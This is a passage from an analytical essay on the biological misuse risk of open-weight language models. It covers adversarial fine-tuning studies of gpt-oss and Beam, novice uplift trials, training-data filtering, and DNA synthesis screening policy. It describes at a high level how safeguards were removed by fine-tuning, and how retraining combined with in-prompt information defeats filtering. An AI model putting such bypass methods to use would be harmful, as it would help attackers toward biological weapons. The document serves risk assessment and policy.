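Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as an attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology and on searching the web. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing power.

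The altered model refused almost nothing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biological tests and did worse on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On most tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

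Testing an open model after harmful training is better than checking whether it refuses. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss but did not give the rival models the same training, so they probably understated what attackers could already do and overstated what gpt-oss would add. On the other hand, they ran all their biological tests at a computer, as stand-ins for laboratory work.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer results for 13 open models. All 13 scored between 48 and 61 per cent on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, above the human experts' reference score of 31 per cent. Beam refused 65 per cent of high-risk biological requests, but ten of the other twelve models refused 36 per cent or less.

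Reflection AI also gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert scored the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

The trial had no group working without a model, so it cannot establish the company's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. The high score also deserves more attention than the zeros. One successful attacker is enough to cause a pandemic, so the risk depends more on the most capable users than on the typical one. The company acknowledges that the sample is too small for firm conclusions and is beginning laboratory trials for stronger models.

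OpenAI and Reflection AI both judged the marginal risk of their models by comparing them with open models already available. This baseline rises each time a stronger open model is released. OpenAI's comparison in 2025 included DeepSeek R1, and Reflection AI's in November 2026 included Kimi K3.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should specify the attacker they have in mind before they test. Doing so would expose a gap in the evidence. OpenAI assumed an attacker who was good at training AI, and Reflection AI recruited people with no scientific education. Neither measured how far a modified open model would help a trained biologist with a laboratory.

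### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from training data, then trained several models on it from scratch. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents, and filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

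The filtered models did worse on questions about biological threats but just as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps. Unlike refusals, filtering therefore remains largely effective after someone downloads the model.

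But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example from a web search. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. The researchers measured knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions.

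OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It roughly halved some of the biological data in gpt-oss's training, and the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that reduction. This does not conflict with the earlier result, which came from removing the data rather than halving it. The LessWrong essay guesses that filtering or unlearning might cut the risk of bioterrorism by a factor of two or three. Even a reduction of that size would be worth having, though the model would be less useful to legitimate virologists.

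### Checking DNA orders

Breaking into a computer takes no special materials, but many ways of making a virus start with DNA ordered from a supplier, who can check what the DNA is for and who is buying it. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and related molecules an outstanding point of control. By 2030, they aim to have more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

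The White House issued a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. It requires people who receive federal money for life sciences to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen every order above a minimum length, and it also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not bind privately funded buyers and takes full effect only in October 2027. Bills to cover the whole American market are before Congress. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

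According to the LessWrong essay, much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from models that help design new weapons. AI could also help buyers evade screening. In a computer-only test of this, Reflection AI gave Kimi K3 an average score of 46 per cent and Beam 28 per cent. Nobody ordered any DNA, so the scores do not show what real suppliers would catch.

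Unlike restrictions on models, screening works whichever model an attacker used, including those already released. It probably offers more protection against misuse of the open models of 2026 than any rule about future releases. Screening is a weaker argument for publishing a much more capable model now, because it is not yet in place.

### Which answers change

Of the five questions for judging a precedent, the answers on repair and the worst possible harm change most when the harm is biological, and both changes count against release. Defenders cannot copy a remedy to everyone at risk, and a single failure could kill millions.

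Models do less of the work in a biological attack than in hacking, at least for now, which favours releasing their weights. Open models have carried out whole simulated intrusions, but a person still has to do the laboratory work in a biological attack. The compiler precedent therefore fits biology better than hacking, because the result still depends on the user's skill. That could change if models become much better at teaching beginners, or if automated laboratories do the work for them.

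Nobody can monitor a private copy of a model, whether it is used for hacking or biology, but in biology a supplier may notice what the user tries to buy. Export controls worked best where sellers had something they could withhold, as DNA suppliers do. Criminals could crack Cobalt Strike after its makers refused to sell it to them, but they cannot copy DNA they have not received.

Whether attackers would have had the help anyway depends, as with hacking, on how far a model goes beyond the open models already available.

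Vulnerability disclosure fails most clearly as a precedent. Publishing a flaw presses the software's maker to fix it, but no company can fix the human body's weakness to a new virus. Telling defenders first would still help, provided they had years rather than months to prepare.
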